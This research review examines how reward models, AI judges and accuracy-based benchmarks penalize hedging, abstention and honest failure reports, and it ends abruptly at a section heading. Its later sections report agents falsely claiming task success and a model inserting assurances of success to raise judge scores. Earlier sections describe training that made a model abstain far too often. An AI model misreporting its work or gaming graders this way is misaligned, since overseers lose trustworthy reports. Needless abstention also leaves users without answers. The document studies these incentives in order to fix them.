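Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings implies that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, hedged texts lost to unhedged ones only about 53% of the time, assuming no pair contained hedges on both sides. The comparison is rough because an opening without an answer is an odd test item, but the reward model may have turned a mild preference into a severe penalty.

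Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, expressed confidence with numbers instead of hedged wording. They attached a random confidence score, either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10, to identical answers. The reward models they tested consistently favored the high scores, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer.

Fein and colleagues found that the problem persists in much newer reward models. They tested five models: three from the company Skywork (one of which led a standard ranking of reward models), one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. The questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and three other collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. They worded each answer either as "The answer is ..." or as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the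 answer is ...".

All five reward models generally scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI's model on the general knowledge questions, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6% of the time. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models picked it less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

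| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | The same, after correction | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer on MMLU | The same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 6.1% | 69.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 2.9% | 82.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 28.3% | 80.4% |
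| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | −3.6 | 37.6% | 48.9% |

The oldest model has the smallest penalty, but it also had the least accuracy to lose, since it does little better than chance on some of these tasks. The stronger models penalized hedging even where doubt was warranted. For example, Skywork's Llama model got some MMLU questions wrong when no answer contained a hedge. On those questions, it still scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 98.6% of the time.

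These percentages measure how often hedging lowered a score, but the derivation depends on how many points hedging added or removed on average. The difference hardly matters for Skywork's models on MMLU, because hedging lowered the score on at least 94% of wrong answers, and the average could rise only if the rare gains outweighed those losses. For the OpenAssistant model, at 37.6%, the average could more easily be either a gain or a loss.

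### Can developers remove the penalty?

Fein and colleagues' correction does not retrain the reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and computes the score from the final list. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. For every new answer they subtracted the part of the activations that lies along this direction:

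h′ = h − α(d · h)d,

where h is the list of activations, d is the direction scaled to length one, and α is the strength of the correction. At α = 1 nothing along d remains, so it can no longer affect the score. Finding d took between 500 and about 1,200 example questions per collection.

The correction nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging, and the models' scores still partly reflected whether a hedge was appropriate. On MMLU, the models scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version in 58% to 75% of cases where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but in only 34% to 50% of cases where they had not. Average accuracy on a broader benchmark for reward models stayed at 70.1%.

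The same figures show some overshoot. On questions the corrected models could answer, the hedged version of a correct answer still scored higher 25% to 42% of the time. A second experiment showed that removing the direction completely can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the label each reward model favored correlated with whether the answer was correct. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's Qwen 8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork's Llama model and from 0.27 to 0.10 in AllenAI's. Applying the correction at half strength avoided these drops, so developers would have to tune it for each model.

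Fein and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate answers on unfamiliar material where the original and corrected models disagreed. The answers the corrected models chose expressed more uncertainty, as intended, but this doesn't show that the uncertainty was warranted. The researchers also didn't train a language model on the corrected scores to see whether it would learn to hedge well.

Leng and colleagues did train language models, using two repairs of their own. One further trains the reward model to favor high stated confidence on answers people preferred and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other adjusts the score during training:

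adjusted score = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 points at 90% confidence and loses 0.8 at 10%. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse, so admitting doubt about a poor answer now pays. The weakness is that an above-average score stands in for being correct. A wrong answer that the reward model scores highly earns even more if the language model states it confidently.

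Both repairs generally reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, without much change in general ability.

### Does rewarding confidence damage calibration?

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary training with a reward model made calibration worse, but their results for Llama 3 8B don't support this. Calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons across six test sets and two prompt styles. However, the prompts in that training run never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no stated confidence to reward.

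In another, more informative run, they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and left the reward model uncorrected. This time calibration error rose in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it rose from 0.46 before training to 0.55 when the model answered directly, while training with the adjusted score lowered it to 0.35. A reward model's bias toward confidence can therefore damage calibration when the training prompts ask for confidence scores. In a second language model, Mistral 7B, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

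In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for confident wording. Despite the title, calibration error on 1,000 exam questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.38). Sahoo measured the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, not the confidence of its prose, so the model could have learned to sound surer without this measure detecting it. The training also lasted only 750 steps.

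### When reward models penalize length

Fixing one bias in a reward model can create the opposite bias. Older reward models favored long answers, so developers curated the training data for newer ones to remove this preference. Fein and colleagues tested the result on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong solution of about 184 words first with a correct one of about 171 words, then with a version of the correct one expanded to about 477 words.

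| Reward model | Picks the correct solution when it is concise | When it is long | When it is long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The OpenAssistant model has the old bias toward long solutions and does no better than chance when choosing between concise ones. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Adding explanation to a correct solution lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points.

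The models preferred a wrong solution to a wordy correct one, which is harder to justify than preferring the more concise of two correct solutions. However, much of the extra text may have been padding rather than careful work, since a small language model added it when asked to make the solution two to three times longer. Fein and colleagues' explanation that the curation went too far is plausible but untested, because they didn't train reward models with and without the curated data.

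The same kind of correction, using a direction for length, narrowed the gap in all five models, though the improvement in Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant. The correction also slightly raised average accuracy, from 62.1% to 62.8%, in a setting closer to actual use, where a reward model picks the best of 64 solutions.

### AI judges

Developers also have language models mark answers as correct or incorrect, often against a reference answer. Lee and colleagues tested five such judges on 1,000 GPT-4 answers, 844 of which were correct. The table shows how many answers each judge accepted as correct, with and without an added hedge.

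| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Four of the five judges accepted hedged answers less often than unhedged ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. Hedging therefore lowers the chance of acceptance at every level of confidence, even though rejecting more wrong answers may look like better judging. With GPT-4o as the judge, hedging lowers the acceptance rate by 19 percentage points if the answer is right and 6.5 if it is wrong. GPT-4 Turbo slightly favored hedged answers, whether or not they were right.

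The penalty for hedging can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. When Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers without changing the content, those answers won only 22.8% of the time. Changing the judge's instructions reduced the penalty but did not eliminate it.

Some of the added hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". A judge could reasonably read that as an abstention, and how to score abstentions is a separate question. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier. Larger judges were generally less affected, so current ones may well do better. However, the high-ranking reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests show that general quality doesn't guarantee this.

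### Do hedges help the people who read them?

Readers treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people decide whether to rely on an AI system's answers to obscure trivia questions or look them up later. Participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with something like "I'm certain". They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. Training a model to drop its hedges therefore makes people check its answers less often.

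In a separate 50-round game with feedback, one group used a system that hedged exactly when it was wrong, and they made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the system was again hedging only when it was wrong. A third group, which saw five needless hedges on correct answers, recovered fully, to 98%. Confident errors did more lasting harm than needless hedges, which is a reason for graders to penalize them more heavily. However, the groups were small, and real models don't place their hedges so precisely.

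In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 participants judged recorded moves by an AI system that was choosing puzzle pieces from a partner's description. The system was right 36% of the time, and most participants could not see which piece it had picked.

| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
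| The system's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With the description, and hedges chosen from the model's own stated uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

The two hedged versions used the same wording but placed the hedges differently. When the researchers placed the hedges on wrong moves, people caught many more errors, with little downside. When the model's own uncertainty determined the placement, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong moves, only slightly more than the 64% expected from random placement. People's acceptance of the correct moves that were hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. People given these hedges distinguished right from wrong moves no better than people given only the description, and possibly worse.

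*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that first-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate in an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), but Poelitz and colleagues report that accuracy in that experiment did not improve. Both accounts say the hedges made people less willing to rely on the system.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual people similar tasks in English and a second language. Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, which fits with hedging being more routine in Japanese. A penalty or bonus that developers set using English raters could therefore be wrong for other languages.

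### Are many hedges empty?

A rater might mark down a hedge because it carries no information, as when a model puts "I think" in front of everything. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people also hedge out of politeness, especially toward someone of higher status. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' hedges did not reliably reflect their internal certainty.

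How closely an answer's wording matches its accuracy varies between models. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty on exam questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the strongly worded ones. Rathi and colleagues found a slight relation between wording and accuracy in GPT-4o and none in two Llama models.

The objection is a good reason to score hedged correct answers lower, but a poor reason to score hedged wrong answers below direct wrong answers. A hedge on a wrong answer is appropriate, even if only by chance. More importantly, a grader cannot tell from one answer whether a hedge is empty, because a model that hedges everything and a model that hedges only when unsure can produce the same sentence. If graders penalize that sentence, training removes useful hedges along with useless ones. Indiscriminate hedging deserves a penalty,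 but developers have to measure it over many answers.

One way to check whether a model's hedges are informative is to turn the wording into numbers. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident various sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55, and a sentence beginning "I'm positive" averaged 90. The hedges are informative if the model's answers with these two kinds of wording are right about 55% and 90% of the time, but not if both kinds are right 70% of the time.

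Poelitz and colleagues' design tests usefulness more directly because it keeps the wording of the hedges fixed, varies their placement, and separately counts how often people accept correct moves and wrong ones. If a hedge lowers both equally, it only makes people warier. Adding a group that sees the same number of hedges in random places would show how much of any benefit comes from placement.

Developers could test a grader in a similar way by scoring three models: one that hedges when unsure, one that hedges equally often but at random, and one that never hedges. Suppose each model answers 100 questions and gets half of them wrong. The first hedges 24 wrong answers and 6 correct ones, and the second hedges 15 of each. At GPT-4o's acceptance rates in Lee and colleagues' test, the first model would lose about 2.7 accepted answers by hedging and the second about 3.8. The model that never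 hedges would score highest, so developers who compared only the first two could wrongly conclude that the judge rewards well-placed doubt.

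## Does scoring by accuracy penalize a model that says it does not know?

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure therefore scores lower on average than an equally knowledgeable model that guesses.

When a model is scored by accuracy, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, while an abstention scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

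Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under accuracy scoring, however uncertain the model is about what the grader will accept. They assume that the model chooses among a finite number of possible answers and that the grader accepts at least one answer other than an abstention. The model must then give at least one such answer a positive chance of scoring a point. The proof doesn't cover questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. BBQ, a test of social bias, contains many of these, including one that describes two people running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb.

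### The break-even rule

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model guesses and is right a quarter of the time, and the other abstains. The guesser gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while the abstainer gets 60 right and none wrong.

| Points deducted per error | Guesser | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

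When wrong answers carry no penalty, scoring by accuracy lowers a model's score because it abstains. If the guesser switched to abstaining, it would make 30 fewer errors but lose 10 points.

With a penalty of L points per error, a guess has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L).

To get the highest score, a model should answer when its confidence exceeds this threshold and abstain otherwise. A one-point penalty sets the threshold at 50%, a three-point penalty at 75% and a nine-point penalty at 90%. At L = 1/3 the threshold is 25%, which equals the guesser's chance of being right, so the two models tie in the table.

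The same rule discourages excessive caution. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model that is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.8 points if it answers and zero if it abstains.

Test designers who don't want to deduct L points for each wrong answer can create the same incentive by awarding L/(1 + L) points for each abstention. With half a point per abstention, the guesser scores 70 and the abstainer 80.

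### How common is all-or-nothing scoring?

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech reviewed ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that appeared on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave almost no credit for admitting uncertainty. The nine included multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

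The tenth, WildBench, may even score an honest "I don't know" below a partly invented answer. It uses AI graders to mark replies to real user requests out of 10. Their instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations (plausible falsehoods stated with confidence). The researchers inferred this ranking from the instructions and did not report how the graders actually score abstentions.

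The count of nine somewhat overstates the problem, because abstention matters less on some of the tests. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and a model has little reason to abstain from that.

On factual questions, scoring by accuracy penalizes a model for saying it does not know enough to reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts. They asked the questions first alone, then with a statement that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

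| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it was wrong more than three times as often. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions was due to abstaining rather than knowing less.

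GPT-5-mini's abstentions were also well placed. Telling it to guess raised its correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed roughly the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. A penalty of little more than a tenth of a point per error would have made abstaining on them worthwhile.

### A consistency check that lowers accuracy

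Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a known remedy for hallucination. They used SimpleQA again, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave its first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

The table shows results before and after the researchers added this check. The penalized score is correct answers minus wrong ones, so readers can calculate the share of wrong answers from the other two columns.

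| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected it. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the check raised all four scores. In GPT-5, it removed about four wrong answers for every correct one. The ratio was lowest in Gemini, at about two to one, so a penalty of just over half a point would have been enough for the check to raise the score there too.

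### Stating the scoring rule in the question

A penalty that only the grader knows about can change which model a developer selects, but the model can't use it to decide how cautious to be on a particular question. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule alongside the question. A rubric might give one point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and nothing for an error, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

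Stating a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty raised all four models' penalized scores even without the consistency check. Grok's rose from 0.02 to 0.22, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.46. Adding the check raised them further, to between 0.17 and 0.55.

Telling the models that there was no penalty for guessing wrong raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, so its ordinary accuracy score had understated how much it could get right.

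Kalai and colleagues report that under open rubrics the check helped at every penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, though, they used a different check. With no penalty, the model should never abstain, so they had it choose the better of its two answers instead. This raised accuracy by one or two points, but it doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy. Their results do show that a developer who builds the check to follow the stated rule no longer has to choose between a good accuracy score and fewer errors.

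The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### How much guessing does accuracy scoring explain?

Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before answering, so a test that states such a rule is less like ordinary use. A test without one can also measure whether a model, without being told, treats a wrong elevator capacity limit as more serious than a wrong acronym. They also acknowledge that their three categories (correct, wrong and abstaining) leave no room for answers such as "I would guess", and that graders' treatment of such wording is a separate source of error. They ran the four models with default settings, so the results aren't a fair comparison between companies.

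Neither the proof nor the experiment measures how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers pursuing accuracy scores. The proof shows only that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, and the experiment shows only that it would lead a developer to reject a useful check.

Some of a model's errors originate in the first stage of training, because some facts appear too rarely in the text for the model to learn them reliably. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to abstain on these questions. The claim that accuracy scoring gives developers too little reason to do this is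 plausible but hard to test from outside a company.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence, because researchers can change the reward and observe what the model does.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

A developer can ask a model for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct, instead of making it choose between answering and abstaining. The developer then needs a scoring formula under which the model does best by reporting its true confidence. The formula in the first section led the forecaster to claim certainty instead.

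The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, meets this requirement. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero when q = p, so the expected penalty is lowest when q = p. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule. The forecaster who believes 70% now expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

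The Brier score is not a sufficient reward on its own, because a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, which is zero for a model that is always wrong and always says that it is wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by subtracting the Brier score from the ordinary reward for correctness:

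reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. For a model that reports its true confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right.

The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, cannot replace the Brier score here because it penalizes confident errors without limit. With that penalty, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

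### Results of training for calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They rewarded one version for correctness alone and trained the other with the combined reward, which they call RLCR. They tested both on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

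| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained with RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other tests, it halved calibration error, and accuracy rose slightly.

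Training on correctness alone raised calibration error on the unfamiliar tests but lowered it on HotpotQA, so its effect is less simple than the researchers' summary that ordinary training "hurts calibration". A likely reason is that the trained model stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. A model that always states 100% has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. Those shares were 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tests, which match the calibration errors in the table. The error fell on HotpotQA because more answers were right, while the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

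For mathematics, Damani and colleagues also tried a short preliminary phase in which the model imitated written analyses of uncertainty. The resulting model had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unrelated tests dropped significantly. They suspect the preliminary phase made the model forget some of what it knew, so the reward itself may not have caused the drop.

Two later papers build on the same reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends it from a single answer to several, with a confidence for each, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

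A model trained this way still answers every question. But if its confidence is accurate, whoever deploys it can apply the break-even rule afterward, withholding answers with less than 50% confidence in a trivia game and less than 90% in a pharmacy. A fixed error penalty during training instead builds one threshold into the model.

### When models learn to abstain too much

*TruthRL* (2025) rewards abstention more directly. It uses a common training method in which the model answers each question several times. Answers that score above the average for that question become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If abstentions and errors both earn −1, the method treats them the same. TruthRL gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so an abstention always scores higher than an error. During training, abstention became more common on one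 group of questions and less common on another, which suggests that the model was not simply learning to abstain on every question.

*KARL* (2026) reports that, under the same fixed rewards, its model began to abstain so often early in training that it stopped learning and never recovered.

The cause is how the training method compares answers. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers that score −1 and two abstentions that score 0. The average reward is −0.75. The method divides each answer's distance from the average by the spread of the group's rewards, which gives each abstention +1.73 and each error −0.58. Lowering the reward for abstaining to −0.99 doesn't help, because the spread shrinks in proportion to the distances and the results are still +1.73 and −0.58. The push toward abstaining is just as strong however small its advantage over an error.

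Once all eight attempts are abstentions, their rewards are identical, so the method has no signal to learn from. The model no longer tries to answer the question, so training can't reinforce a correct answer, even if the model might have learned to give one.

The penalty itself does not favor this overshoot, which is a failure of training. In the earlier example, a model that abstains on all 100 questions scores 0, while one that abstains only when it has to scores 60. But a model that is usually wrong early in training may be right to abstain then, and may get stuck abstaining. If TruthRL's model started out knowing more, that would explain why fixed rewards worked for TruthRL and failed for KARL, but neither paper's results settle this.

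KARL adjusts the rewards to what the model currently knows. *TIAR* (2026) also replaces the fixed setting, with a method that adapts to the difficulty of each question, so developers don't have to specify in advance how harmful an error is. This makes training easier, but developers still have to judge the harm, because a model that answers medical questions should abstain more readily than one that answers equally difficult trivia.

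### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. An AI grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

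The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect replies divided by all replies that are not correct:

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. A rate of 50% means that half of the replies that weren't correct were wrong answers, not that half of all replies were wrong. The net score is the percentage of correct replies minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so each wrong answer loses one point.

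The table combines results from two Artificial Analysis pages, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the benchmark's page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" follow from the other two figures in the same row.

| Model, fall 2026 | Correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
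| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |

Accuracy and net score again rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model. Per 100 questions, it gave 10 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also 18 more wrong ones (about 22 compared with about 4). Carbon is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

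OpenAI's models resemble Anthropic's in this respect. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. If a model's accuracy rose from 60% to 70% while its rate rose from 50% to 59%, it would give 17.7 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 20. But the gap between 4% and 59% is far too wide for this to explain. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same leaderboards, so the incentive to guess evidently doesn't produce the same result for every developer.

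The leaderboards have changed a little since Kalai and colleagues' review. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to how often a model avoids hallucinating when it does not answer correctly. The index also includes a revised Humanity's Last Exam, which asks models to state their confidence but still scores them only on correctness.

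The 5% component penalizes careless guessing. A model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its index score by guessing on another question only if it were more than about 58% sure of the answer. Of the 15 points available for AA-Omniscience, Carbon gets about 10.3 and Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4.

But the formula can reward abstaining more than answering correctly. Suppose a model with Fable 5.1's results correctly answered one more question per 100 instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the index. It would still make 22 errors, but out of 31 non-correct replies instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 68.8% to 71.0%. That would subtract 0.11 points, leaving its overall score slightly lower.

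The margin in this example is so small that rounding in the published figures could erase it, but the problem grows as models improve. With these weights, replacing an abstention with a correct answer lowers the index whenever the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions the model fails to answer correctly. At 90% accuracy, this happens at any hallucination rate above 20%. The net score doesn't have this fault, because replacing an abstention with a correct answer always adds a point. Dividing errors by all questions, instead of only those the model failed to answer correctly, would also fix the index.

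## Do graders penalize a model for reporting that it failed?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and usually ends with a report of what it did. If the task was impossible or the agent failed at it, an honest agent reports that the work is unfinished. A grader that rewards only completed tasks gives no credit for that report.

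Suppose a completed task earns 1 point and an honest report of failure earns h points, usually 0. An agent that falsely claims success earns the full point if the grader misses the falsehood, which happens with probability m, and otherwise loses c points. The false claim has an expected reward of

m − (1 − m)c,

so honesty has the lower expected reward whenever

m > (h + c)/(1 + c).

When an honest failure report earns no points (h = 0), the break-even rule is the previous section's rule for guessing, with m, the chance that the grader misses a false claim, in place of the chance of being right. If false claims also carry no penalty when caught, a model scores higher on average by falsely claiming success, even if the grader misses only one false claim in a thousand. With a one-point penalty, false claims score higher on average only if the grader misses more than 50% of them. Giving 0.2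 points for an honest report raises that threshold to 60%.

Giving an agent h points for honestly reporting failure reduces what it gains by succeeding from 1 point to 1 − h, so a grader that can't tell impossible tasks from hard ones may teach agents to give up early. Developers can avoid this by scoring admissions of failure separately from the task.

A program that inspects only the finished work doesn't penalize an agent for reporting that it failed, because a failed task scores zero whether the report is honest or false. But if the grader reads the report, or if the agent can make the tests pass without doing the task, admitting failure can score lower than hiding it.

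### How AI judges score admitted failures

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analyzed 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which agents change flights or issue refunds and a program checks the resulting database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success, 753 ended with an honest admission or a handoff to a person, and the rest were ambiguous.

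Five AI judges then assessed whether the agent had completed the task in a sample of runs. Advani compared pairs of failed runs, one in which the agent falsely claimed success and one in which it honestly reported failure. In about 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the judge and its instructions, the judges were more confident that the honest run had failed.

The judges had a good reason for this, since an admission of failure is strong evidence of failure. Someone who asks only whether the task was completed should want the judge to use that evidence. But when a developer uses the verdict as a reward, the signal is inverted, because the honest agent scores lower although both failed.

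The runs also differed in more than their closing messages. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, judges saw only the agent's calls to other programs, with no closing message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still rated the honest failures as more failed under all three sets of instructions, so confident wording can't be the whole explanation.

A small test by Advani comes closer to a matched pair. Rewriting honest closing messages as confident claims of completion changed the judges' verdicts in about 20% to 25% of cases. If all those changes favored the agent and the verdict were the reward, a false claim would score 0.20 to 0.25 points more on average than an honest report of the same work. Advani calls the test preliminary, and all five judges date from 2025 or earlier.

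Training can reinforce such claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what software tools will return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from AI judges without making the predictions more accurate. But in another test the paper cites, persuasive answers containing nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

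### Tasks made impossible by design

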